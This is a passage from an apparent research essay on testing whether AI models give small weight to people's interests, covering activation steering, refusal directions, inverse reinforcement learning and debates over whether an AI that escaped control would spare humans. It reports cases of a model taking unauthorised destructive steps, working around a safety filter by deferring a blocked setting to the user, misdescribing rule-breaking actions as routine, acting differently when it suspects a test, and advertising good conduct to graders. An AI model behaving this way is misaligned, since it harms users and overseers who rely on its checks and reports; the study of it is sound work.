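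Finer steps won't always be enough. Between 0 and 1, the averse agent's curve could equally come from an agent with no aversion, whose pull towards the risky idea levels off as the idea becomes more salient. The investigator therefore has to separate salience from aversion. One way is to describe both routes in the prompt, so that the risky one is salient whatever the strength of the feature. Another is to remove the aversion during otherwise normal runs, as in the last row of the table, but this requires knowing where in the network the aversion acts.

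### Judging harm and refusing

Other work has located part of what produces refusals. To find a refusal direction, researchers average a model's activity over harmful requests and subtract its average over harmless ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 requests of each kind. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing such a direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of harmless ones stayed at zero. The same direction worked across different kinds of task, so refusal seems to be a fairly general response.

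Judging a request harmful appears to be separate from refusing it. According to *HARC* (2026), researchers in 2025 found a distinct harmfulness direction by doing the same subtraction at the last token of the user's request. The refusal direction comes from a later token, between the request and the reply. So a model can represent harm without being committed to refuse. It might also refuse without weighing the harm against anything. If training has linked the words and ideas of unsafe code to refusing, amplifying the feature could trigger a refusal whatever the stakes.

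In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), adding a harm direction to a small model raised refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. This doesn't establish such a reflex, because a model that cared about harm would do the same if the steering led it to represent a harmless request as harmful. Like the false cheese signal in the maze, the added vector changes how the options score on R2, and the model's response to a false score can still reveal that it gives R2 weight.

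Offering a safe alternative helps to distinguish a model that weighs the risk from one that refuses by reflex at any strong danger signal. If the experimenter amplifies the feature only at the tokens that describe the risky route, the first model should switch to the safe route and the second should refuse the whole task. Steering at every token removes this contrast because it marks the safe route as unsafe too.

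The experimenter can also amplify the feature while removing the refusal direction. If the model then takes the safe route, the risk signal influences its choice by some path other than refusal. If the model goes back to searching for credentials, the effect of amplification probably depended on the refusal response. The model might still care about the risk, because its concern might act through refusal, as a person's concern may act through a habit of saying no. The experimenter would still have to remove the refusal direction without amplification and see whether risky actions became more common. After the removal, the model still refused 20% of harmful requests, which suggests that one direction may not capture the whole refusal response.

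### Moods, rigor and stopping to think

Another Anthropic experiment changed what the model did without relying on refusals. The researchers took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive that the user hadn't authorised, cut each transcript just before the destructive step, and had the model continue it. They steered it with emotion vectors and persona vectors, the latter made by contrasting the model's activity when prompts give it different personalities.

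Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model pause to think less often and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, or a "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" character had the opposite effects. In unsteered runs, positive emotions were more active, and negative emotions and rigor less active, before destructive steps than before pauses to think in otherwise similar transcripts.

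Anthropic measured the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each vector. Any effect the two share cancels out, so this guards against general disturbance better than the experiment on unsafe code did. But the results cover only the vectors that had reliable effects, out of a large panel of candidates, so those effects may be smaller on new transcripts.

Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative emotions and rigor push it to deliberate, which makes the risks more salient. If so, the result is modest evidence that the model isn't completely indifferent, because thinking about a risk shouldn't change the choices of a model that gives no weight to anything the risk affects. But the model could be thinking about the wrong risk, such as breaking its own work or annoying a reviewer with the destructive step.

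The model may also be like the agent that values the user's intent highly but usually forgets it. Suppose a model mentions the risk of a destructive action in 20 of 100 runs and takes the action in 2 of those, but takes it in 60 of the other 80. Its overall rate of 62% suggests that it hardly cares, yet it nearly always stops after mentioning the risk. The runs that mention the risk may differ in other ways, so the investigator should add a prompt to consider consequences to randomly chosen runs. If the prompt prevents most of the destructive actions, the problem is mainly inattention. A model that gives the user's intent only a small weight would usually consider the consequences and still go ahead.

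### When the violation seemed legitimate

In Anthropic's second incident, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting in a script that Mythos Preview was writing. The model acknowledged that the block was right, but then planned to leave the setting out of the script and have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, though the text mentioned none of them.

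Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the circumvention of a check, without showing that the model thought circumvention was wrong. Taken alone, the features could suggest that the model knew it was doing wrong and did it anyway. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggest that the model thought the task needed the setting and that leaving the decision to the user was "the right call". If so, the model saw the workaround as respecting the user, and choosing it doesn't show how much weight the model gives to that respect. The verbalizer may also have invented the justification.

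The filter blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script. This doesn't settle whether the model was indifferent either. The second block could have convinced a well-meaning model that the workaround was unacceptable, but it also removed any benefit from continuing, so even an indifferent model would have had a reason to stop.

Later models gave similar readings. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists patterns in transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version. In one pattern, the model took a consequential step that the user hadn't asked for while internally representing the user as having approved it. In another, the model described its action as routine while internally representing it as against the rules. Even if a model gives users' wishes a large weight, a false belief that the user had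 approved could fully explain the first pattern. Such a belief can't explain the second unless the model also believed that the rule didn't matter to anyone.

The same card gives reason to doubt explanations taken from a model's visible reasoning. Sometimes the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the readings suggested that it had decided before it started reasoning. In such a case, if the model wrote that it had considered the user's interests and found them outweighed, that wouldn't describe how it made the choice.

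### Suspecting a test

Anthropic also checked simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour for signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested. Such signs appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, usually only in its internal activity, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company showed such signs.

The researchers then suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and cooperation with users who wanted help with misuse rose the most. As a control, they suppressed directions made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Suppressing these directions had effects that were smaller or indistinguishable from chance.

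The results were less clear when Anthropic repeated the experiment on Mythos 5 with weaker steering, 200 scenarios and five control vectors. Suppressing a direction for behaving differently when observed clearly increased misaligned behaviour, but some control vectors had comparable effects. Suppressing a second direction increased misaligned behaviour without significantly reducing talk of being tested, and suppressing the third had effects no larger than the noise in the controls. Five controls are also too few for a strong comparison by rank, because a target vector no different from the controls would still have a one in six chance of producing the largest effect.

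In the transcripts that changed most, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning but then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its final output. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may affect whether the model acts on concerns more than whether it notices them. The model may give users' interests some weight only when it suspects a test, or it may instead give weight to how its behaviour will look to an evaluator. An investigator can distinguish these possibilities by suppressing the suspicion and checking whether the user's stakes still affect the model's choice.

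Steering has already shown that one apparent sign of respect for users was at least partly a response to grading. In some coding environments used for training, a version of Mythos 5 tended to announce that it had followed the user's instructions and to advertise its good conduct. Suppressing its representations of a grader made these announcements less frequent and lowered its reward.

Suspicion of a test can also make a caring model look indifferent. The September card describes cases in which the model complied while seeming to think that the environment was fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse. A model that cares about real people has little reason to refuse if it believes that nobody can get hurt, so its compliance doesn't show indifference. Acting on that belief would still be dangerous if it were false.

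Detecting whether a model suspects a test is uncertain. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared verbalizer descriptions, probes that measure activity along the test-related directions, and the model's own answers when asked whether a conversation was real. The three agreed only weakly, so an investigator who wants runs free of suspicion should require a low score on all of them.

### The controls a verdict needs

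A verdict about a weight needs more than one dramatic refusal. The following protocol applies the steering to a choice between a risky route and a safe one, both described in the prompt:

1. Cut real transcripts just before the risky step and have the model continue each one many times. Count risky actions, safe actions and refusals separately.
2. Measure the feature's activation in unsteered runs, and express every strength as a multiple of it. Amplify in steps, such as 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 4, and suppress in steps down to zero. Give most weight to strengths that the feature reaches in ordinary text.
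3. Steer only at the tokens that describe the risky route. Then steer at the safe route instead, which should push the choice the other way if the model is comparing risks.
4. Repeat each strength with at least 19 random directions of the same length. If the target has a larger effect than all 19, the probability of this by chance is at most 5%. Add some unrelated features that are normally active in code, because the network may barely respond to a random direction.
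5. Include a positive control, such as a vector known to change this kind of choice.
6. Remove the refusal direction, both with and without amplification of the feature.
7. Suppress signs that the model suspects a test, and repeat the main comparison with low and high stakes for the user.

As in tests of choices, the investigator should fix the main comparison and the steering strengths in advance. The next table lists the results that would favour each explanation.

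| Change to the run | Small weight, outweighed | Refusal reflex that only a strong signal triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Slight amplification at the risky route | slightly more safe actions | no change |
| Slight suppression at the risky route | slightly more risky actions | no change |
| Strong amplification at the risky route | mostly safe actions | mostly refusals of the whole task |
| Strong amplification, refusal direction removed | safe actions, if the concern has another path | risky actions return |
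| Random directions of the same length | no consistent change | no consistent change |

A model could have both a small weight and a reflex. Slight steering would then shift its choice, and strong steering would make it refuse. If slight steering has no effect in either direction, the investigator can report only an upper bound on the weight, and only if the positive control worked.

Detecting the effect of a small change in the signal also takes many runs. Suppose the concern normally adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the safe route, and the model would otherwise choose each route about equally often. Doubling the signal adds another 0.1, a shift that took about 6,300 trials per condition to detect in the tests of choices. Quadrupling it adds 0.3, which takes only about 700 runs per condition to detect, but this moves the model further from its normal state and relies more on the assumption that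 the effect grows in proportion to the signal. Testing first at the higher strength, and then near the normal level with the larger number of runs, would show whether that assumption holds.

Researchers also have to run the protocol on the version of the model that people will use. Anthropic found that the way individual features affected behaviour often changed during the later stages of training. Over those stages, the model cheated on tasks and exceeded instructions more often, but acted destructively and deceived slightly less often. For some of the bad behaviour, a simple text search of the training data found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour. A model may therefore take a risky step largely out of trained habit, and a feature that restrained the habit in one version may have little effect in the next.

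## Testing by further training

Steering changes a network's activity for a single run but not its parameters. An investigator with access to the parameters can also work out how they would change if training resumed. In the gradient test, the investigator measures the direction in which R1 and R2 would each push the parameters, without updating them. In the retraining test, the investigator updates the parameters by briefly rewarding the network for R2, and compares how fast it learns with how fast a network known to have no concern for R2 does.

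### Slopes that cancel

Let J1 and J2 be the policy's average scores on R1 and R2. Training on J1 + w·J2 converges to a point where no small change in the parameters raises the sum. Both scores can still have nonzero slopes there, as long as J1's slope and w times J2's slope cancel. When both slopes are nonzero, w is the negative of J1's slope divided by J2's slope.

Suppose the network has one parameter, θ. The competing objective, J1 = −(θ − 1)², peaks at θ = 1, and the weak one, J2 = −θ², peaks at θ = 0. The weighted sum J1 + wJ2 peaks at θ = 1/(1 + w), so training with w = 0.05 stops at θ = 0.952. The slope of J1 there is −2(θ − 1) = 0.095 and the slope of J2 is −2θ = −1.905. The ratio of their sizes, 0.095/1.905, recovers w = 0.05. Training with w = 0 stops at θ = 1, where J1 has no slope but J2 has a slope of −2, so an indifferent network could still improve on R2 but not on R1. Measured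 slopes have some error, though, so a result near zero again only sets an upper limit on w.

### False weights

A network trained on R1 alone can show nearly the same slopes if its training ended early. If a run starts at θ = 0 and each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, θ is 0.956 after 14 steps, and the test gives a weight of 0.046 for an objective that was never in the reward. A run that starts at θ = 2 approaches 1 from above and gives a weight of −0.042 after 14 steps. If an unfinished run and a weighted run stop at exactly the same θ, they produce the same network, and only the training record can show which run produced it.

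Having more parameters usually removes the coincidence. If we add a parameter φ that matters only to R1, J1 becomes −(θ − 1)² − (φ − 1)². The weighted run ends with φ = 1, so J1 has a slope only in θ, where it is opposite to J2's. The unfinished run ends with both parameters at 0.956, where J1 has a slope of 0.088 in each. A weight of 0.046 on J2 cancels the slope in θ, but no weight can cancel the slope in φ, because J2 does not depend on φ.

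In a network with a million parameters, the cosine similarity between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.001. Early stopping is therefore a poor explanation for slopes that point in almost exactly opposite directions. But R1 and R2 are rarely unrelated, because whatever makes an honest solution more likely tends to affect both. A sibling network trained on R1 alone and stopped equally early gives a fairer baseline.

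Weight decay can create a false weight even when training has finished. A common form subtracts a multiple of θ² from the objective, which has exactly the same effect as R2 in the one-parameter example. If the multiple is 0.05, a network trained only on R1 stops at θ = 0.952. The investigator should include such penalties in the sum, at their known sizes, before solving for w.

The ratio of the slopes can't measure w if the objectives never conflict. For example, if J2 also peaks at θ = 1, both slopes are zero at the end of training whatever w was, so the ratio is 0/0.

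Sharp choices cause another problem, because the ratio can reflect the threshold at which the agent would switch options rather than the agent's actual weight. Take the earlier choice between a cheat that scores (10, 0) and honest work that scores (9, 4), and let the parameter be the log-odds of honest work. If p is the probability of honest work, the slopes are −p(1 − p) for R1 and 4p(1 − p) for R2, so the ratio gives 0.25 for every p. An agent that cheats 99.99% of the time produces the same ratio whether its weight is 0 or 0.2. The ratio is more informative when one parameter governs many choices with different thresholds, because the choices on which the agent wavers then contribute most to both slopes.

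### Recovering weights from policy gradients

The gradient test comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Many methods in that field repeatedly guess a reward, train a policy on it, and compare the result with the observed policy. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, skip the training and look for the reward weights that bring the observed policy's gradient closest to zero. Setting every weight to zero would do this trivially, and multiplying all the weights by ten would not change which policies are optimal, so they require nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, weights of 1 and 0.05 become 0.952 and 0.048.

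This makes a reported zero hard to interpret. As with Obj-Disco, the true weight may be negative. The method also drops any objective that never becomes relevant under the observed policy, in effect assigning it a weight of zero even though the recorded runs contain no information about it.

Pirotta and Restelli also prove a bound on how much errors in the gradients can change the recovered weights. Let ε be the largest error in any objective's gradient, and ρ the radius of the largest ball that fits between the estimated gradients. The recovered weights are within √(2(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²))) of the true ones. If ε is a tenth of ρ, this bound is about 0.10. The weights (0.952, 0.048) are only 0.067 from (1, 0), so the bound couldn't rule out indifference at that precision.

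Their main experiments used a standard control problem in which a controller trades accuracy against effort. They drew 20 sets of random weights for each size of problem, and with suitable gradient estimators, the errors in the recovered weights fell as the number of recorded runs rose from 10 to 1,000. In the smallest problem, the plain estimators did worse with 1,000 runs than noise-corrected versions did with 10. Weights drawn at random are almost never exactly zero, so these experiments don't measure how often the method would give a small weight when the true weight is zero.

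An optimal policy must have a gradient of zero, but a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a policy is optimal, since the gradient is also zero at the worst point. Several rewards can also make the gradient zero, as the identifiability theorems suggest. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli choose among these rewards by curvature, preferring the one that most penalises departures from the observed policy. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for steep rewards is the observer's assumption.

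*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for deciding whether an objective belongs in the sum at all. The method scores each candidate list of reward terms by the gradient the list leaves unexplained plus a penalty for complexity, and chooses the list with the lowest score. In 50 simulated trials with five candidate lists, it usually chose the one that matched the true reward, and occasionally a simpler one. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate, so the method favours simple lists when there are few runs. In the one-parameter example, omitting R2 leaves a slope of 0.095 unexplained. If including R2 added more than that to the penalty, the method would drop it despite its weight of 0.05.

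If training is unfinished, an observer can use copies of the network saved along the way to estimate the reward weights. At θ = 0.5, the slopes of J1 and J2 are 1 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on R1 alone moves θ by 0.1, while a step on R1 + 0.05·R2 moves it by 0.095. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses such differences to find the weights that best explain a series of updates. The paper tests the method on a simulated grid with five areas, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. A single update was enough to recover the weights when the gradient estimates were accurate, and several updates could compensate for noisy estimates. The method also worked on some learners that didn't follow the gradient directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues,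 2024) extends the approach to rewards that only a neural network can represent. With this extension, the observer doesn't have to list the objectives beforehand, but also doesn't get a single number for w.

An observer recovers from updates the weight in the training reward, so they would find a substantial weight on not tampering even for the agent that protected only files marked "do not edit".

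### Training towards the weak objective

The retraining test doesn't require the network to be at an optimum, but its result is easy to misread. Suppose that in the earlier toy networks, each step of training towards R2 raises the multiplier on R2 by 0.001 until it reaches 0.25. The weighted network starts at 0.01 and needs 240 steps, while the disconnected one starts at zero and needs 250. The blind network has no multiplier to raise and might need thousands. A tester who compared the first two only with the blind network would find them both much faster, and might conclude that both had a suppressed concern for the user.

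Fast learning is therefore good evidence that the network has kept something useful for R2, but weak evidence that it has kept a concern. It may have kept only an ability, like the bilingual model's Korean.

### How quickly good behaviour comes back

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measures how fast a model recovers from harmful training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, from a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice instead of secure code left 0.5% misaligned.

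One explanation is that training on the flawed code suppressed the model's concern for people without removing it, and a little good data brought it back. Measurements inside the models fit this. A "toxic persona" feature was more active in the misaligned models, and steering against it reduced their misalignment. But we can't attribute the speed to a surviving concern without also knowing how fast a network that had never behaved well would learn from the same examples.

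Results in the opposite direction make that explanation less convincing. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes repeated cycles of good and bad training in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Forty good examples greatly reduced its misaligned answers, and new bad data could misalign it again. If a quick return to earlier behavior proved a suppressed motive, the model would have both a suppressed concern for people and a suppressed wish to harm them. A simpler explanation is that it had learned to imitate both caring and harmful characters, and a little training was enough to select either one.

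Retraining doesn't always restore good behaviour completely. Wang and colleagues found that some bad behaviours hadn't fully reverted after 180 steps, and that the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% on the standard questions, but some misalignment remained when the prompt set up a coding task. A tester who retrains a network and then checks only ordinary prompts could overestimate how much good behaviour has returned.

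Some misaligned models hardly recover when they are realigned. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports an average harmfulness score of 0.07 for the original models. A full-size model misaligned through trivia questions fell to 0.18 after realignment. The smallest model, misaligned through code, scored 0.21 before realignment and 0.23 after. Since the original models all behaved well, slow relearning can't prove that a network never had the disposition.

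Early dispositions also do not necessarily return by themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on different mixes of pretraining text and later gave them further harmless training in multiple-choice questions and Python. The models generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining mix.

### Relearning after unlearning

Researchers who study unlearning, who try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, also have to tell suppression from removal. The simplest test is to teach the model the information again and count the training steps it needs. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited models to suppress a secret and then trained them on it. The edited models gave the secret a probability above 90% after one to three steps, but the unedited model also needed two. When the unedited model needs about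 as many steps as the edited ones, the count reveals little about how much each retains.

The researchers also trained the models on background text that never included the secret. The unedited model's probability of producing the secret reached 99.998% at the first step. The edited model's stayed below 0.26% for all fifty steps, and a randomly initialised network's stayed below 1.6%. By this measure, the edited model resembled one that had never learned the secret, but a probe could still read the secret perfectly from its internal activity. A model can therefore retain information that indirect training fails to bring back.

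Keeping the test answers out of the training data is still a sound precaution, because otherwise the model may learn them during the training. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a procedure by Deeb and Roger in which the model trains on paragraphs about a concept that don't directly answer the test questions. If the model can then answer those questions again, it had probably suppressed the information rather than lost it. In tests on 18 concepts, the recovery levelled off by the second pass through the text. Someone testing for concern could similarly reward a coding agent for protecting users' files and then check whether it also protects their passwords, which the training didn't cover.

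Training data that leaves out the answers can still help for the wrong reason. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text in the same format about other people or things restored forgotten answers, but text on the same topic in a different format didn't. *BLUR* (2025) finds that harmless text reverses unlearning better the more it overlaps with the text used for unlearning. So the agent that starts to protect passwords may have picked up a style of answer. To check, the tester can train another copy on examples in the same format, but where the rewarded choice has nothing to do with the user.

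If saved copies of the network are available, the tester can also check which parameters change. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compares the changes that erased a concept with the changes during its recovery. Even training on unrelated material brought the knowledge back, and the changes mostly reversed the erasure. If retraining towards R2 reverses an earlier stage that suppressed it, that is evidence that the network is recovering something it had before rather than learning something new. What it recovers could still be knowledge rather than caring.

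### Retraining only the last layer

A tester can narrow down what a network has kept by freezing every layer except the last and retraining that one. Suppose an image classifier tells cows from camels mainly by whether the background is grass or sand. It correctly labels 95% of ordinary photographs but only 40% of photographs of cows on sand. The tester retrains the last layer on a few hundred photographs in which the animal and the background vary independently, and accuracy for cows on sand rises to 90%. When a last layer is trained the same way on top of a randomly initialised network, accuracy reaches only 55%.

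The frozen layers didn't change, so they must already have carried useful information about the animal. But the result doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on that information. Any weight it gave the animal's shape at the final step was in the old last layer, which the tester has overwritten. A classifier that gave shape no weight could improve just as much. The tester should therefore keep the old layer and first check whether changing the shape signal changes that layer's output. In a language model, the comparison between R1 and R2 may happen well before the last layer, so retraining only the last layer could miss it.

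### Controls for knowledge and concern

Knowing about the user's interests should help a network learn to serve them and also help it learn to work against them. Concern should make the first easier and the second harder. A tester can therefore train one copy of the network towards R2 and another away from it. With the toy networks, and the same 0.001 per step, the results would be:

| Network | Steps to a multiplier of 0.25 | Steps to a multiplier of −0.25 |
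|---|---|---|
| Blind (doesn't compute R2) | many | many |
| Disconnected (w = 0) | 250 | 250 |
| Weighted (w = 0.01) | 240 | 260 |
| More strongly weighted (w = 0.1) | 150 | 350 |

A weight of 0.01 produces a gap of 20 steps. If the standard deviation across repeated runs is 25 steps, the tester needs about 25 runs in each direction for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

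Real networks may show a gap for other reasons. Human writing probably contains more examples of programmers respecting users than deliberately thwarting them, which could make respecting users easier to learn even for an indifferent network. The most useful control is therefore a network that started from the same pretrained model and has as much information about users, but gives their interests as little weight as possible. Developers could train it on many choices in which any weight on R2 lowers its reward, including choices where working against the user lowers R1. Tests of its choices can then put a low upper bound on that weight. A second control, trained with a small known weight on R2, would show whether the test can detect a concern of that size.

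The networks also need to start with similar behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the slope for a choice between two actions is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. An agent that works honestly half the time therefore starts learning about 25 times as fast as one that does so 1% of the time, even if both care equally little. The tester can choose tasks on which the networks behave alike at the start, or reduce the problem by training them on written examples of the desired choice.

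Finally, some networks learn everything quickly, so the tester can train another copy of the target towards something it represents well but has no evident reason to care about, such as using single instead of double quotation marks. If the target learns to respect users faster than its low-weight sibling, learns to thwart them more slowly, and learns about quotation marks at the same speed, a retained concern is the better explanation. If it matches the sibling in all three, the tester can use the sibling with the small known weight to judge how large a concern the test could have missed.

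## What a small weight would be worth

Suppose the tests consistently show that a network gives people's interests a weight of one millionth. If the network ever controlled a trillion dollars, it might spend nothing on people, or nearly all of the money, rather than a proportional $1 million.

### A weight is not a share of resources

Suppose an agent buys x1 units of what it mainly wants at price p1 and x2 units of people's wellbeing at price p2, and maximises x1 + w·x2. A dollar spent on x1 adds 1/p1 to the total, and a dollar spent on x2 adds w/p2. The agent spends its whole budget on whichever adds more, so it buys wellbeing only if the relative price, p2/p1, is below w. If w is one millionth, a unit of wellbeing would have to cost less than a millionth as much as a unit of what the agent mainly wants.

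Now suppose the agent maximises log x1 + w·log x2. This has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar adds less the more the agent has already spent on the same thing. After the agent has spent s1 dollars on x1 and s2 on x2, one more dollar adds about 1/s1 if spent on x1, or w/s2 if spent on x2. The best split makes these equal, so s2 = w·s1, and x2 gets w/(1 + w) of the budget. That is about a millionth when w is a millionth, whatever the prices. If wellbeing doubles in price, the agent spends the same amount on it and buys half as much.

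Returns can also diminish for only one of the two objectives. The table assumes a weight of one millionth, a price of $1 for each good and a budget of $1 trillion.

| The agent maximises | It spends on people |
|---|---|
| x1 + w·x2 | nothing |
| x1 + w·log x2 | a ten-thousandth of a cent |
| log x1 + w·log x2 | about $1 million |
| log x1 + w·x2 | all but $1 million |

In the last row, the agent spends its first million dollars on x1. Another dollar of x1 would then add only a millionth to the total, the same as a dollar spent on people, so the agent spends the rest on people.

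The logarithm is unrealistic in that it falls without limit as x2 approaches zero, so the agent in the third row would never leave people with nothing. With log(1 + x2) instead, the agent would still spend about $1 million of its trillion on people, but it would spend nothing on them if its total budget were below $1 million.

### The price of sparing people

The difference between a weight and a share matters in a dispute over what a powerful AI would do with people if it escaped human control. Christiano, who argued that training hardly acts on very small concerns, uses "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He thinks a trace of kindness may be enough for an AI to spare people. He notes that people kill cows when they gain something by it, but not for arbitrarily small reasons, and he is confident that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its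 resources on protecting weak creatures. Since humans are the only intelligent minds we can compare an AI with, he finds it strange to be 90% confident that its level of kindness would be below a trillionth.

His other premise is that an AI would give up little by sparing people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. People might have to live in shelters while the AI's industry boiled the oceans. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources, though probably still less than a billionth.

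These estimates are shares, and a reader of the post objected that caring slightly about people needn't mean giving them a small share. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies and had to give up one of them to spare people, it would lose only a billionth of its resources, but that galaxy would hold a hundred billion stars. Suppose R1 is the number of galaxies and R2 is 1 if people survive. The switching threshold is then 1, so a weight of one millionth on R2 would be too small to make the AI spare people. If R1 is instead the logarithm of the number of galaxies, the threshold is one billionth, and the same weight is more than enough.

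Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that could achieve. He thinks this kind of caring is natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The reply makes his position consistent, but his definition assumes the favourable shape. Someone who has measured only a small weight still has to find out which shape the caring has.

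### Many ways to care a little

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an AI with a trace of concern would care about the right thing. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagined an AI that spends a trillionth of its resources granting people's wishes, leaving only the most careful people alive and well. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares thinks there are many ways to satisfy the preferences of weak agents, and that few of them are good for the agents.

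He also doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An objective that takes few resources to satisfy can still go unmet if the agent prefers a similar use of those resources. Suppose an AI gives a weight of one millionth to people getting what they want, and the same weight to people being agreeable. Leaving people alone scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while altering them scores 0.9 and 1 and takes the same resources. The AI would alter them, because that is worth 1.9 millionths and leaving them alone is worth 1 millionth, even though it gives some weight to what people want and could easily spare the resources to leave them alone.

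Christiano answered that ordinary people try something else when they find that the creatures they are trying to help hate the help. He argued that respecting others usually includes respecting their autonomy, and that an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of what people would want on reflection to see that they don't want to die. Soares partly accepted this and became more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive but change them to suit itself. He thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 for that outcome. But he still expected well-meaning help to go badly if it gave the weaker side power before they had the wisdom to use it.

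Oliver Habryka, another participant, argued that an AI's concern for people might not survive its own thinking. Someone in an earlier age might have been appalled that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky. People today do nothing for those gods because they no longer think in those terms, not because they have become callous. An AI might likewise drop "the preferences of existing people" as a confused idea. Others replied that an AI with any kindness at the start would avoid changing itself in ways it would find horrifying. That reply applies to changes the AI can foresee, but a series of small changes, each acceptable at the time, could still leave it with values the original AI would have rejected.

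Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI with partly humanlike values from one that has the right values but gives them a low weight. Diminishing returns could help people if the AI had the right values at a low weight, because it would act on them once it had enough of everything else. If its values were only partly humanlike, more resources would only let it pursue the wrong thing more thoroughly. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

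The supplement lists other outcomes that could count as caring a little about people. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and say they don't expect AIs to care even this much.

Here too, the weight might be on a stand-in, but the stakes are much higher. The coding agent that protected only files marked "do not edit" would have seemed to care about tampering in every project that contained those words. Listing conceivable stand-ins doesn't show how likely each one is, though. A network trained on a vast amount of human writing can probably distinguish "people want to live their own lives" from "people want every wish granted at once". Neither side has much direct evidence about whether training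 attaches a weight to the ordinary meaning or to something near it.

### When something else outweighs it

Even an AI that cares a little about exactly the right thing may have a stronger motive that conflicts with it. One critic of Christiano pointed out that people may spend over a millionth of their resources on protecting animals but spend far more on raising animals for food. Christiano agrees that slight kindness is no guarantee. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, because AIs might fight over control, fail to coordinate on sparing people, find that sparing them takes more resources than expected, or have some other preference about humans that conflicts with their survival.

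Redwood Research distinguishes three ways people might die. Killing them might help the AI take over, its industry might destroy what they need to live, or it might actively want to kill or drastically alter them. A tiny concern for people would help mainly in the second case, where the AI would give up little by sparing them. It would do little in the other two, because sparing people would mean giving up something the AI wanted much more.

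Even in the second case, a tiny concern might not be enough. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a large loss. If several AIs were racing to expand, any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. If the AIs that care least win the most resources and build the next generation, competition could remove slight concerns altogether unless the AIs agreed to stop competing. Or an AI might simply never get round to building the shelters, as people and organisations seldom handle their smallest priorities well.

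Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance that an AI in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. This implies roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to protect people from industrial expansion. After adding the other causes of death, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes the post as low-effort notes. The 85% includes the possibility that someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate the AI for keeping people alive, so it doesn't measure how likely an AI is to care. In the discussion afterwards, Greenblatt attributed about 60% of the figure to such trades.

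A sceptical reader of the post described what a useful trace of caring might look like. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for itself and 10 for each star it gives to people. It would lose about 8 billion points by killing everyone, so it would give up to 8 million stars to avoid that. But it would never give people a star they didn't need to survive. Whether this AI cares a little or a lot depends on which of the two choices a tester offers it. The reader thought training had only about a 1% chance of producing such a motive in an AI that took over, since developers who could instil it would probably have prevented the takeover.

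### What present networks can add

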